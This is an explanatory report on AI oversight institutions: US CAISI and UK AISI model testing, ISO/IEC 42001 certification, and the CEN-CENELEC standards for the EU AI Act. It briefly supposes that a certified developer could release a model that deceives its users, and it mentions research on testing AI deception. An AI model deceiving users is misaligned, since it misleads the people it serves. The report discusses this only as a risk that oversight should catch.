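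Other safeguards have weakened too. In August the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026). Wyden, a Democrat, was mainly concerned about the census, but he named NIST among the bodies at risk. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that sued for them.

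### Whether the tests affected releases

The claim about influence rests mostly on what happened to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On Friday 12 June 2026, government officials called the company at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw them, citing a threat to national security. By 5.30 pm the Commerce Department had sent a letter restricting where Anthropic could offer the models and to whom. This account comes from one unnamed source, cited by Axios and relayed by Demir (2026) in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*. The restrictions were export controls, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

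The same source claimed that Anthropic had already completed the government's pre-release tests and received approval to deploy Fable. If so, one part of the government cleared a model that another part then forced off the market within days. But the source described events from the company's side ("we immediately sought to understand") and didn't name CAISI as the tester. The government gave Anthropic no details of the threat, so outsiders can't tell whether it overruled the test results or acted on something it learned after the tests ended.

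Transformer adds that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before its withdrawal and that Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. It attributes the decision to a struggle between senior officials, outside advisers and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI played a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Journal separately reported that a White House memo on national security left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

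Still, influence is hard to see from outside. A briefing can change a minister's mind without anyone telling a reporter, and a developer may quietly fix a flaw that CAISI found. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that no rule required officials to use, or even read, the test results when making the decision.

### How UK AISI works with outside researchers

UK AISI's researchers publish papers on their own and with university colleagues. This work produced the institute's safety case templates and sketches. Academics who write a paper with the institute can contribute methods that its staff lack and learn what testers find difficult. If the work involves an unreleased model, the institute's obligations to developers may limit what the paper can include.

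It also pays for research elsewhere. It funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the British public funders UKRI and ARIA, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

Grants give academics more freedom than testing agreements do. A mathematician who studies whether one AI system can reliably check another's work needs no access to Anthropic's latest model and no permission to report that an approach has failed. But methods developed on small public models may not work on the most capable ones. An institute that both funds research and tests frontier models could help by trying a promising method on a model that the grant holder can't access.

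The companies' money raises a question of independence. Anthropic helps pay for the fund, and the institute that runs it also tests Anthropic's models. This is better than a direct grant because a public body stands between the company and the researchers. It would still be awkward if the institute came to rely on a company's contributions while finding fault with its products. The institute can reduce the problem by keeping backers out of decisions on individual grants and by publishing who makes them.

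Funded research has no obvious standard to inform yet, because the European Commission has not requested one on alignment. A good test for deception in AI models would therefore have to be used elsewhere first, perhaps in a developer's own framework, a safety case or the institute's testing practice, and a standards committee might eventually adopt it. Standards take years to write, so a fund launched in 2025 is unlikely to have changed one by 2026.

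### Money, staff and results compared

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and UK AISI's funding at almost six times as much. The AP counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

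| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10–15 million | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | A small team with strong technical staff | More than three times as many |
| Power to demand a model or block its release | None | None |
| Leadership | An acting director, who also runs NIST, in November 2026 | A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025 |
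| Visible findings on unreleased models | Public assessments halted in June 2026 | Several in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents |

The last row needs some care because system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and the tests it went through, may leave out findings that the developers received in confidence. According to Transformer, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. UK AISI has more money and staff and can spend more time on each model, which may explain the difference. But CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the cards don't mention.

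It also means some of the British institute's most visible results reach the public through the companies it tests. That is better than not publishing them, but a developer can choose how to word a finding and how prominently to present it.

UK AISI seems to have more influence within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These links help its findings reach people with power, but the institute is not independent. It is part of a government department and no law of its own protects it, so a future British government could silence it much as the White House silenced CAISI.

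### Voluntary access or legal powers

The best argument for voluntary access is that developers have already given so much of it. CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations, though it had no power to require them. Developers removed safeguards, waived their terms of service and in some cases gave access before release. A law could require the same things, but a reluctant company can still document its model poorly and reply to testers slowly. Voluntary agreements are also easier to change than laws. The companies and CAISI renegotiated theirs in 2026, while a law on testing could be out of date within a year of passing.

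Companies also have reasons to cooperate. They get free expertise, including from people with access to classified information, and a government test may reassure customers. OpenAI has publicly asked for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. That could reflect concern about safety, though OpenAI might also prefer a technical body it already knows to the national-security officials competing with CAISI.

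The case against these agreements is that a company can withdraw when a test matters most. A developer racing to release a model has the strongest reason to skip a test that might delay it, and a new developer may never sign an agreement. No one has to act on the results, either. The AP draws a comparison with cars. The US road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer, crash it into a wall and publish the results without the manufacturer's permission. CAISI can do something similar with a model that is already on sale, but it needs the developer's permission to test one before release.

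The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos also shows that the US government has the power to restrict models. It used export controls to get both withdrawn within a day, but it lacked a known procedure setting out which tests count, what result would justify a restriction, and how a company could respond. The official who can order a withdrawal should at least have to explain in writing how the decision relates to the test results, even if part of the explanation is secret.

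Congress has been considering smaller steps. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent organisations to audit frontier developers. Each developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer, which reported these plans and favours a stronger CAISI, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

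Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it might not have prevented the halt in publication. The White House could order the halt because CAISI is part of the executive branch, and it could give the same order to a CAISI with the power to demand models from companies. That power could even make political control of the centre more attractive.

So a legal duty to publish has the best chance of protecting CAISI's independence. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release. Officials would remove dangerous details, and an inspector general would check that they had removed nothing else. Developers could still refuse to take part, but the public would know that a report was missing, and customers and investors could ask why. Britain could adopt the same rule for UK AISI, preferably before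 a government has a reason to oppose it.

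## ISO/IEC 42001 and the route through international committees

CAISI and UK AISI each belong to one government, which can change their instructions or stop them from publishing. International standards are harder for any one government to control, because national standards bodies draft them together and vote on them. Much of this work on AI happens in SC 42, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its members wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Companies can get a certificate for meeting it, but the certificate is weak evidence of how their models behave.

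SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, with Wael William Diab of the United States as chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2023). At that meeting, members resolved to include societal concerns in their programme, alongside more technical subjects such as data and testing. Countries take part through their national standards bodies. Those that join as participating members, or P-members, vote at every stage, while the rest vote only on the last two drafts.

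### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the procedure in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The current edition applies from 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), and replaces the separate rules that SC 42 and other information technology committees used to follow. A new standard normally goes through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Formal period | What it takes to move on |
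|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another eligible organisation proposes a standard, with a first draft or an outline | 12-week vote, which the chair can cut to eight | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | None | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment on the technical content | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
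| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and can add comments | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the P-members voting in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote on a text that can no longer change technically | 6 weeks | The same majorities |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | |

The votes and comment periods alone take about 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing and revising the text. A committee can skip the committee draft if its experts already agree, and it can publish straight after the enquiry vote if the text needs no technical changes. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. A committee may spend up to two years on preliminary work before the proposal, which doesn't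 count towards the 36 months. Three years is therefore a reasonable expectation for a contested standard, and five is possible.

The two tests in the enquiry vote can give different results. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and nine against. The draft passes the first test with 70% in favour but fails the second because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, only nine of the 40 votes are negative and the draft passes. Without those ten votes, it would still pass if three of the nine opponents gave no technical reasons, because ISO and IEC would not count their votes, leaving 21 for and six against.

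Before the voting stages, the committee relies on consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't need unanimity. Its leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they can't, they may still go ahead, and the opponents can appeal.

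An objection is much weaker than a veto. At its meeting in Versailles in October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 decided to hold a vote on a proposed template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application, over objections from Germany and the United Kingdom. Both countries could still vote against the proposal itself.

### ISO/IEC 42001 from draft to adoption

Work on ISO/IEC 42001 took place under the earlier rules. The British Standards Institution (BSI) released the draft for public comment in Britain on 14 November 2022 as *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022). The text was then at or close to the enquiry stage. National bodies voted on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), between 6 October and 1 December 2023. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18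 December, according to Genorma's standards catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023).

The standard was published thirteen months after the British public draft, and most of the drafting was done before that draft appeared. Anyone who first heard of the standard in October 2023 was too late to change its technical content.

The resulting standard is 51 pages long, and ISO sells it for 225 Swiss francs (ISO, 2023). An organisation that adopts it has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the impact of its systems, and decide how to treat the risks. It also has to check that staff are competent, audit itself, have its managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. One annex lists controls, and another explains how to implement them. The standard has the same structure as ISO's other management standards, so a company that already follows the one on information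 security can add AI to its existing procedures.

National bodies have since adopted the text. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical version in July 2024 as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). A European edition followed, which Slovenia's standards body, SIST, issued in May 2026 as *Information technology* (2026).

### What a certificate attests

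Separate certification bodies, not ISO itself, certify companies. Their auditors check whether a company has the management system that the standard requires and whether staff follow it.

In the earlier hospital example, the message-sorting software missed 15% of urgent messages from patients writing in a second language. An auditor would ask the company that supplies the software for its risk assessment, the name of the person responsible and the record of its last internal audit. The company could still get the certificate if it had measured the miss rate, judged it acceptable under its own criteria and documented the decision, because the standard sets no maximum miss rate. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" so that each organisation can choose methods that suit its own systems. ISO likewise describes it as a way to manage risk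 across an organisation, without looking at the details of particular AI applications.

The certificate is even weaker evidence that a model is aligned. A frontier developer could hold one and still release a model that deceives its users, if the developer had followed its own process for assessing that risk. The developer also defines the scope of its management system, so a buyer should check whether the certificate covers the product on sale. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with yearly checks, so one certificate can outlast several generations of models.

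The certificate is still useful when outsiders can't see a company's tests, because it gives them some evidence that the company follows its own policies. If a developer's policy required a risk assessment before every release and staff had skipped the last two, a competent auditor should notice. Studies of older management standards have examined the separate question of whether certified companies behave better in practice.

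SC 42 was slower to write rules for the auditors. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, its members registered preliminary work on a guide to auditing against 42001 in April 2024, four months after that standard was published, and also approved a handbook for small firms. Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006* shows that ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certification bodies, had only passed its enquiry vote by 17 October 2024. So for at least the first ten months, certifiers worked from general rules on auditing management systems, with no international standard on what an auditor of AI management should know.

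### How a researcher gets in

An academic can comment on a public draft without joining anything, as was possible in Britain in 2022. To help write the text, the academic normally has to join a national committee, such as BSI's ART/1 in Britain or INCITS/AI in the United States. The national body can then nominate the academic to an SC 42 working group.

A specialist can best influence a standard in the working group. The group proceeds by consensus, so someone from a small country can prevail with a good argument about how to define a test. Each country casts one vote in the later ballots, so an academic first has to persuade their national committee, where company employees may outnumber researchers.

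A think tank can instead try to become a liaison organisation, which takes part without voting. There are three categories:

- **Category A** organisations work with the whole committee. They can attend its meetings, nominate experts and propose new standards.
- **Category B** is only for intergovernmental bodies that want to follow the work.
- **Category C** organisations contribute to a single working group, and their representatives cannot lead it.

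For every application, ISO or IEC first consults the standards body of the applicant's home country, and then two-thirds of the P-members voting must support it. The applicant must be a non-profit with a process for consulting stakeholders and reaching consensus. Category A also requires members from across the world or a broad region. Most think tanks have staff and donors but no such membership, so they would have to work through an international network or professional society. The rules also exclude small research groups without members, however good their research.

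Those who do get into a committee are entitled to a response to every comment, which commenters on NIST's framework were not. Committees treat comments from Category A and B organisations the same way as those from countries. The secretariat records what was done with each comment, but it circulates this record to members, so the public still can't easily trace a clause to the person who suggested it.

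The Directives do not set a fee for experts. National bodies make their own arrangements, and some charge organisations for a seat. Travel costs are easier to estimate. SC 42 met in Seoul in April 2024 and in Versailles that October. If a trip costs €2,500 on average and takes a week, attending two meetings a year for three years costs €15,000 and takes six working weeks. The €15,000 is nearly twice the roughly €8,000 that the EU's StandICT programme has paid each of its experts on average. Working groups are supposed to meet electronically where they can, which reduces travel but not the hours the work takes.

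The time commitment is probably the harder part for academics. A standard can take longer to write than a research grant lasts, and an expert who stops participating can lose the seat and be unable to rejoin the working group for a year. ISO and IEC own the copyright, and a standard doesn't name its drafters as a paper does. A university that promotes people for their publications therefore gives them little reason to spend three years on a standard.

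### The AI Standards Hub

Britain's AI Standards Hub tries to make the first steps easier. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, which is the national institute for data science and AI, BSI, and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. A researcher can look up a standard in the Hub's database, discuss it in a forum and read a guide to the stages of development that standards bodies share. The researcher can then comment on open drafts on BSI's website. Shortly before the British comment period on ISO/IEC 42001 closed, the Hub published a last call with directions to the draft.

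This addresses the basic problem that many researchers do not know a draft is open until it is too late, but it does not give them a grant, a committee seat or a vote. The Hub was still active in 2025, when it helped SaferAI write *Safety Frameworks and Standards*.

No clause of 42001 is known to have come through the Hub, but this is weak evidence that none did, because comments aren't attributed to the Hub when they reach SC 42. A researcher sends a comment to BSI, and if the national committee accepts it, SC 42 receives it as a British comment. The Hub could ask BSI to publish which public comments it passed on, which would show what the Hub contributed.

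### NIST's zero drafts

NIST goes further and writes text for standards committees. Since March 2025 it has been preparing "zero drafts", meant to give a committee a nearly complete document at the proposal stage. NIST first asks the public which topics to choose. For each topic, it releases an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it after further comments, then submits the result to a standards body. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* says the sources of input include emails, listening sessions run by outside organisations, and the NIST AI Consortium, which has a task group for one of the drafts.

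NIST chose two of its four initial topics, documentation and testing. By the end of July 2026 it had published a full draft on documentation but only an outline on testing. Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September, after which NIST planned to revise it and submit it to INCITS/AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, it will go through the usual stages. As of July, NIST had submitted neither text, so no committee had adopted wording from either.

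*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a draft containing templates for describing datasets and models to the public. It uses "shall" and "should" as ISO does, so that the committee won't have to rewrite it. It also covers conflicts between aims, such as when test results that help a buyer judge whether a model is suitable could also help an attacker.

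The draft covers a model's architecture and parameters, but not the rest of the system around it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. This exclusion matters a great deal for safety because two chatbots could have identical model documentation even though only one has a filter. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, had asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz left systems for future work because they found too little established practice to build a standard on. They invited reviewers to suggest how to include more components without having to cover everything.

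That exchange is easier to follow than most lobbying in this field because the request, the draft and NIST's reason for the exclusion are all public. Readers can also check whether the organisation's argument had any effect on the final version. NIST also says it may acknowledge significant contributions by name, which would give academics a form of credit that ISO doesn't offer.

The approach does give one country's agency, NIST, the advantage of writing first. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST expected no more influence over the eventual standard than a typical contributor to a national body. By July 2026 it expected to "contribute heavily", though still as one contributor among many. Other countries can amend or reject the text, but they will be discussing NIST's templates and its decision to leave out systems.

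It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. NIST took 16 months from the announcement to a first full draft, and those months don't count toward ISO's 36-month limit. If SC 42 accepted the document in spring 2027 and used all the time allowed, the final vote would come in spring 2030, five years after the project began. If countries agreed on nearly everything, the committee could skip much of the drafting and might finish by the end of 2027. A zero draft can shorten the writing but not the voting periods, and even a complete text won't help much if countries disagree about its content.

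### Speed against acceptance

Critics argue that this system is too slow for frontier AI, and the dates support them. BSI released the draft of 42001 for comment 16 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If the drafters had included a benchmark and pass mark, these would probably have been out of date by publication. NIST and two security agencies went from a workshop to published practices on AI incidents in five months, but they did so by consulting far fewer people on the text.

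ISO/IEC 42001 has aged fairly well because it contains little about particular models, which is also why a certificate provides little information about them. A committee that needs years to agree tends to choose requirements that will stay valid for years, and most of those concern organisations, vocabulary and records. The 36-month limit may strengthen this tendency, because the easiest way to save a late project is to drop the disputed parts.

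The case for writing standards by consensus is that other countries accept them. World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status, and an Indian supplier and a Slovenian customer can now refer to the same requirements. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how much companies need shared standards. It cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and a company that sells in most of the world would prefer uniform rules. But small exporters may need them even more, because they can't afford a compliance team for each market.

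Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 but still needed EN 18286 for the AI Act. Countries found it easier to agree on what a management system looks like than on what the law should require of it.

ISO and IEC have faster options than a full standard. When a subject is still developing, a committee can publish a technical specification after an eight-week vote if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve. It can also publish competing specifications. When the need is urgent, it can adopt an outside organisation's existing document as a "publicly available specification". A university's method for testing AI agents could reach an international committee this way, although governments may give it less weight than a full standard.

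It seems most sensible for agencies and researchers to publish test methods for frontier models first, because they can correct errors within months, and for committees to then standardise the parts that survive. Speeding up SC 42 would not by itself produce an alignment standard, because its members would still have no agreed test to vote on.

ISO standards are slower to agree on, and they are also harder to undo. The White House could on its own order deletions from NIST's framework, but to remove a clause from an ISO standard, the United States would have to propose a revision and persuade most of the other countries to vote for it.

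## European standards for the AI Act, written by CEN and CENELEC

Like ISO standards, the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act are voluntary. But following them can strengthen a company's legal position, because an authority then has to prove that the company is breaking the Act. These two private associations therefore have a large say in what the Act means in practice for high-risk AI. By December 2026 they were known to have finished one standard, on quality management. The rest were about 20 months behind the first deadline, and the delay had helped persuade EU lawmakers to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI.

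### What the Commission may decide

The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. In June 2025 it replaced that request, known as M/593, with an amended version, M/613, to match the final law. JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. The Commission has a lot of power at the beginning and end of the process and much less in between.

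| Step | Who decides | What the Commission may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, and then CEN and CENELEC, which have to accept it | Choose the legal requirements to cover, set a deadline and demand progress reports | Make them accept |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts | Write the text or settle its technical content |
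| Public enquiry and formal vote | National standards bodies | Follow the process | Vote |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Cite the standard in the Official Journal or refuse to | Rewrite it |

Even after the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

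In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that, for the AI standards, seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers without a vote. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They can warn the drafters early that a text would fail the final assessment, so that the Commission doesn't have to reject it after years of work.

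The Commission often hires outside consultants to assess standards, but it decided to use its own staff for the AI Act standards. In February 2025, two months before the drafts were due, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them as a rehearsal. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover.

The officials used a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for such reviews. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, so that a company can show objectively that it complies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would fail both criteria because it lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance and tests. The criteria are easy to meet for the format of a log file, but much harder for robustness or human oversight, where researchers still disagree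 about what to measure.

If a finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own rules, which the Act calls common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if a standard failed its assessment. It might also issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. If the Commission refused to cite a standard, companies would have to wait for a corrected text or for a substitute that the Commission has not begun to write.

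### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and the amended request gave them until August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides that JTC 21 presented to national officials. The European Parliament's timeline of the Act gives the second deadline as August 2025, probably by mistake, since that would have left the committee only two months.

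JTC 21 gave the national officials three main explanations: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus among many different interests took time, and the subject had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard before. The third explanation complicates the case for broader participation, because academics and civil society groups are more likely to be newcomers than the standards staff of a large company. Their inexperience is a reason to train new members earlier rather than exclude them.

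The timetable was also unrealistic from the start. The first request allowed 23 months to write standards in ten areas, but the EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, 14 months into that period. An international standard on a contested subject can easily take three years, even though its drafters don't usually have to match the articles of a law that is still changing.

Borrowing from ISO would have saved time, but the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because its definition of risk and the purpose of its management system differ fundamentally from those in the AI Act. In ISO's management standards, risk broadly concerns an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company selling hiring software could manage the risk of losing customers well even if its software unfairly rejected qualified applicants.

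By September 2025 JTC 21 had shortened its administrative steps and found more resources. It had also asked national bodies to submit better comments that reflected a national consensus. It still expected the first standards to arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The high-risk duties were then due to apply on 2 August 2026, so companies could expect to face them before any of the standards were available.

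### The short cut of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what they called exceptional measures, intended to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

First, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send each one to the responsible working group "for information and final comments". Normally, the working group writes the text and agrees on it.

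Second, if the public enquiry went well, a draft could skip the formal vote normally held on the revised text. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version of the standard.

Members of the committee objected that the shortcut weakens consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied, in effect, that the process remained open because working groups would still see the drafts and the enquiry would be public. They had also consulted the groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. ISO allows a similar shortcut only for texts that need no technical changes, whereas CEN and CENELEC are prepared to publish first and make the changes later.

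During the enquiry, a consumer group might notice that a draft lets a company check its hiring software for bias using only people the company has already hired. This check would miss qualified applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected. On the normal route, the working group could correct the clause before the formal vote. On the shortcut, if the national bodies approved the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC would publish it with the mistake. Unless the Commission noticed and refused to cite the standard, companies that used the flawed check would be presumed to comply with the law.

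The next version would correct the clause, and JTC 21 has promised to start on it immediately after publication. But the new text would need its own enquiry and Commission assessment, so the flawed one could easily stay in force for a year or more. The burden falls more heavily on consumer groups and trade unions because they depend on their comments and, unlike national bodies, can't vote against a draft at this level.

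The boards had a fairly good excuse when they took the decision, because an imperfect standard in late 2026 might have been better than none for companies that already had legal duties. That excuse weakened in July 2026, when lawmakers postponed those duties by more than a year. JTC 21 could now use some of that time to deal with serious comments before publication, at least where a mistake would affect people's safety or rights.

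### One standard by December 2026

The first standard to get through the process was EN 18286, on quality management. One of JTC 21's working groups drafted it, and CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft, prEN 18286, to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. A later entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. So this standard does not seem to have skipped the formal vote, although the October measures were already in place.

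CEN and CENELEC adopted the text in July. The Commission cited it on 14 October and announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* reported.

EN 18286 specifies how companies that provide AI systems should set up, run and maintain a quality management system. It applies to every sector and covers governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle. It brings a presumption of conformity only for Article 17 of the Act, so *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) exaggerates when it says that "this standard changes everything".

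Much of what EN 18286 leaves out is in the standards still to come. In September 2025 JTC 21 listed five foundational standards:

- a framework for trustworthy AI
- risk management
- quality management
- cybersecurity
- a framework for conformity assessment

It was also working on more specific standards, including some on datasets, bias and computer vision. None except EN 18286 seems to have been cited in the Official Journal by early December, when Arthur Cox was still reporting that citation as news and mentioned no other. Some drafts may have been close to completion, but CEN and CENELEC had only a few weeks left to meet their fourth-quarter target.

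EN 18286 took 349 days to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply. Companies would then get the standard on the day those duties began, with no time to put it into practice.

This is only one case, and other standards could go faster, since JTC 21 and the Commission now have more experience and skipping the formal vote would save some time. But a quality management standard was probably among the easier ones to write, because drafters could learn from decades of similar standards. A standard on robustness or bias has to specify how to test an AI system, which experts disagree about most.

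### How the delay moved the law

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, changed the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text. That was six days before the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

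There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that the Act treats as high-risk because of their use, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. This is 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules.

The European Union says in the preamble that it made the change because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. It says these delays together made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

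The postponement was fair to companies that had waited for instructions, but it sets an uncomfortable precedent. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the standards, which are optional in theory, were not ready. AI providers help write those standards, and some of them would benefit from a delay. None of the reasons JTC 21 gave for the delay suggests that anyone stalled on purpose. Still, if late standards can postpone a rule, its opponents have a reason to argue for another round of discussion.

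The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless lawmakers pass another amendment.

It is hard to estimate how much money the standards will save or cost. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel examined this question in a 2025 interview study of 23 organisations. Interviews can uncover costs that survey designers would not think to ask about, such as the time an engineer spends working out which clause applies. But they are a poor basis for estimating an average cost, and 23 organisations is a small sample for a law that covers hospitals, banks and toy makers. Even if the 23 had been chosen at random, a cost that none of them mentioned could still affect up to about one organisation in eight.

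The study is also limited because no harmonised standard for the Act existed in 2025, so anything the organisations said about the cost of following one was a forecast. Those that would have to pay also had a reason to predict high costs. Repeating the interviews with companies that have adopted EN 18286 would be more informative, particularly if the study compared them with companies that chose another way to comply.

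Small providers probably have the most at stake, because much of the work of setting up a quality management system is the same however many customers a company has. A system that cost €100,000 a year, for example, would take up 10% of revenue at a company with sales of €1 million and 0.1% at one with sales of €100 million. The Omnibus simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies, which reduces this gap but can't remove it.

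### Who sits on the committee

Experts in JTC 21 come from more than 20 countries. According to the Council of the EU slides, they represent large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and non-governmental organisations. When the Ombudsman asked for a breakdown of the experts by type of employer, the European Commission replied that it had no official statistics. The committee's online list of members shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

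The Commission could offer only the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to those results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give a share for any of the four groups.

This figure doesn't show whether industry dominates the committee. Suppose 52 of 100 experts belong to the four groups, but 12 of those are independent consultants whose main clients are AI companies. Counting them as industry raises its share from 48% to 60%. The headcount also doesn't measure how much time each expert can give. A company can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft text in between, while an academic may manage one meeting a month.

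Four organisations have a recognised role under EU law as representatives of interests that would otherwise be weak in standards work. All four follow JTC 21, and the EU helps to pay for them:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | What it does in JTC 21 | Average EU grant per year, for all its standards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
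| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

These groups have influence out of proportion to their number. For example, Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286. But the four grants total about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover everything from toys to machinery as well as AI. A Commission evaluation published in 2025 found that the organisations still struggled with the length and costs of the work and a shortage of people with the right skills. Other organisations take part without the same status as these four, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and Algorithm Audit.

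Industry has a legitimate place on the committee. The Commission argues that drafters need engineers who understand the technology and that companies will be the main users of the standards. An unworkable test would not protect anyone. But these reasons don't justify keeping the companies' names from the public.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of the working group behind EN 18286. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to its case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025).

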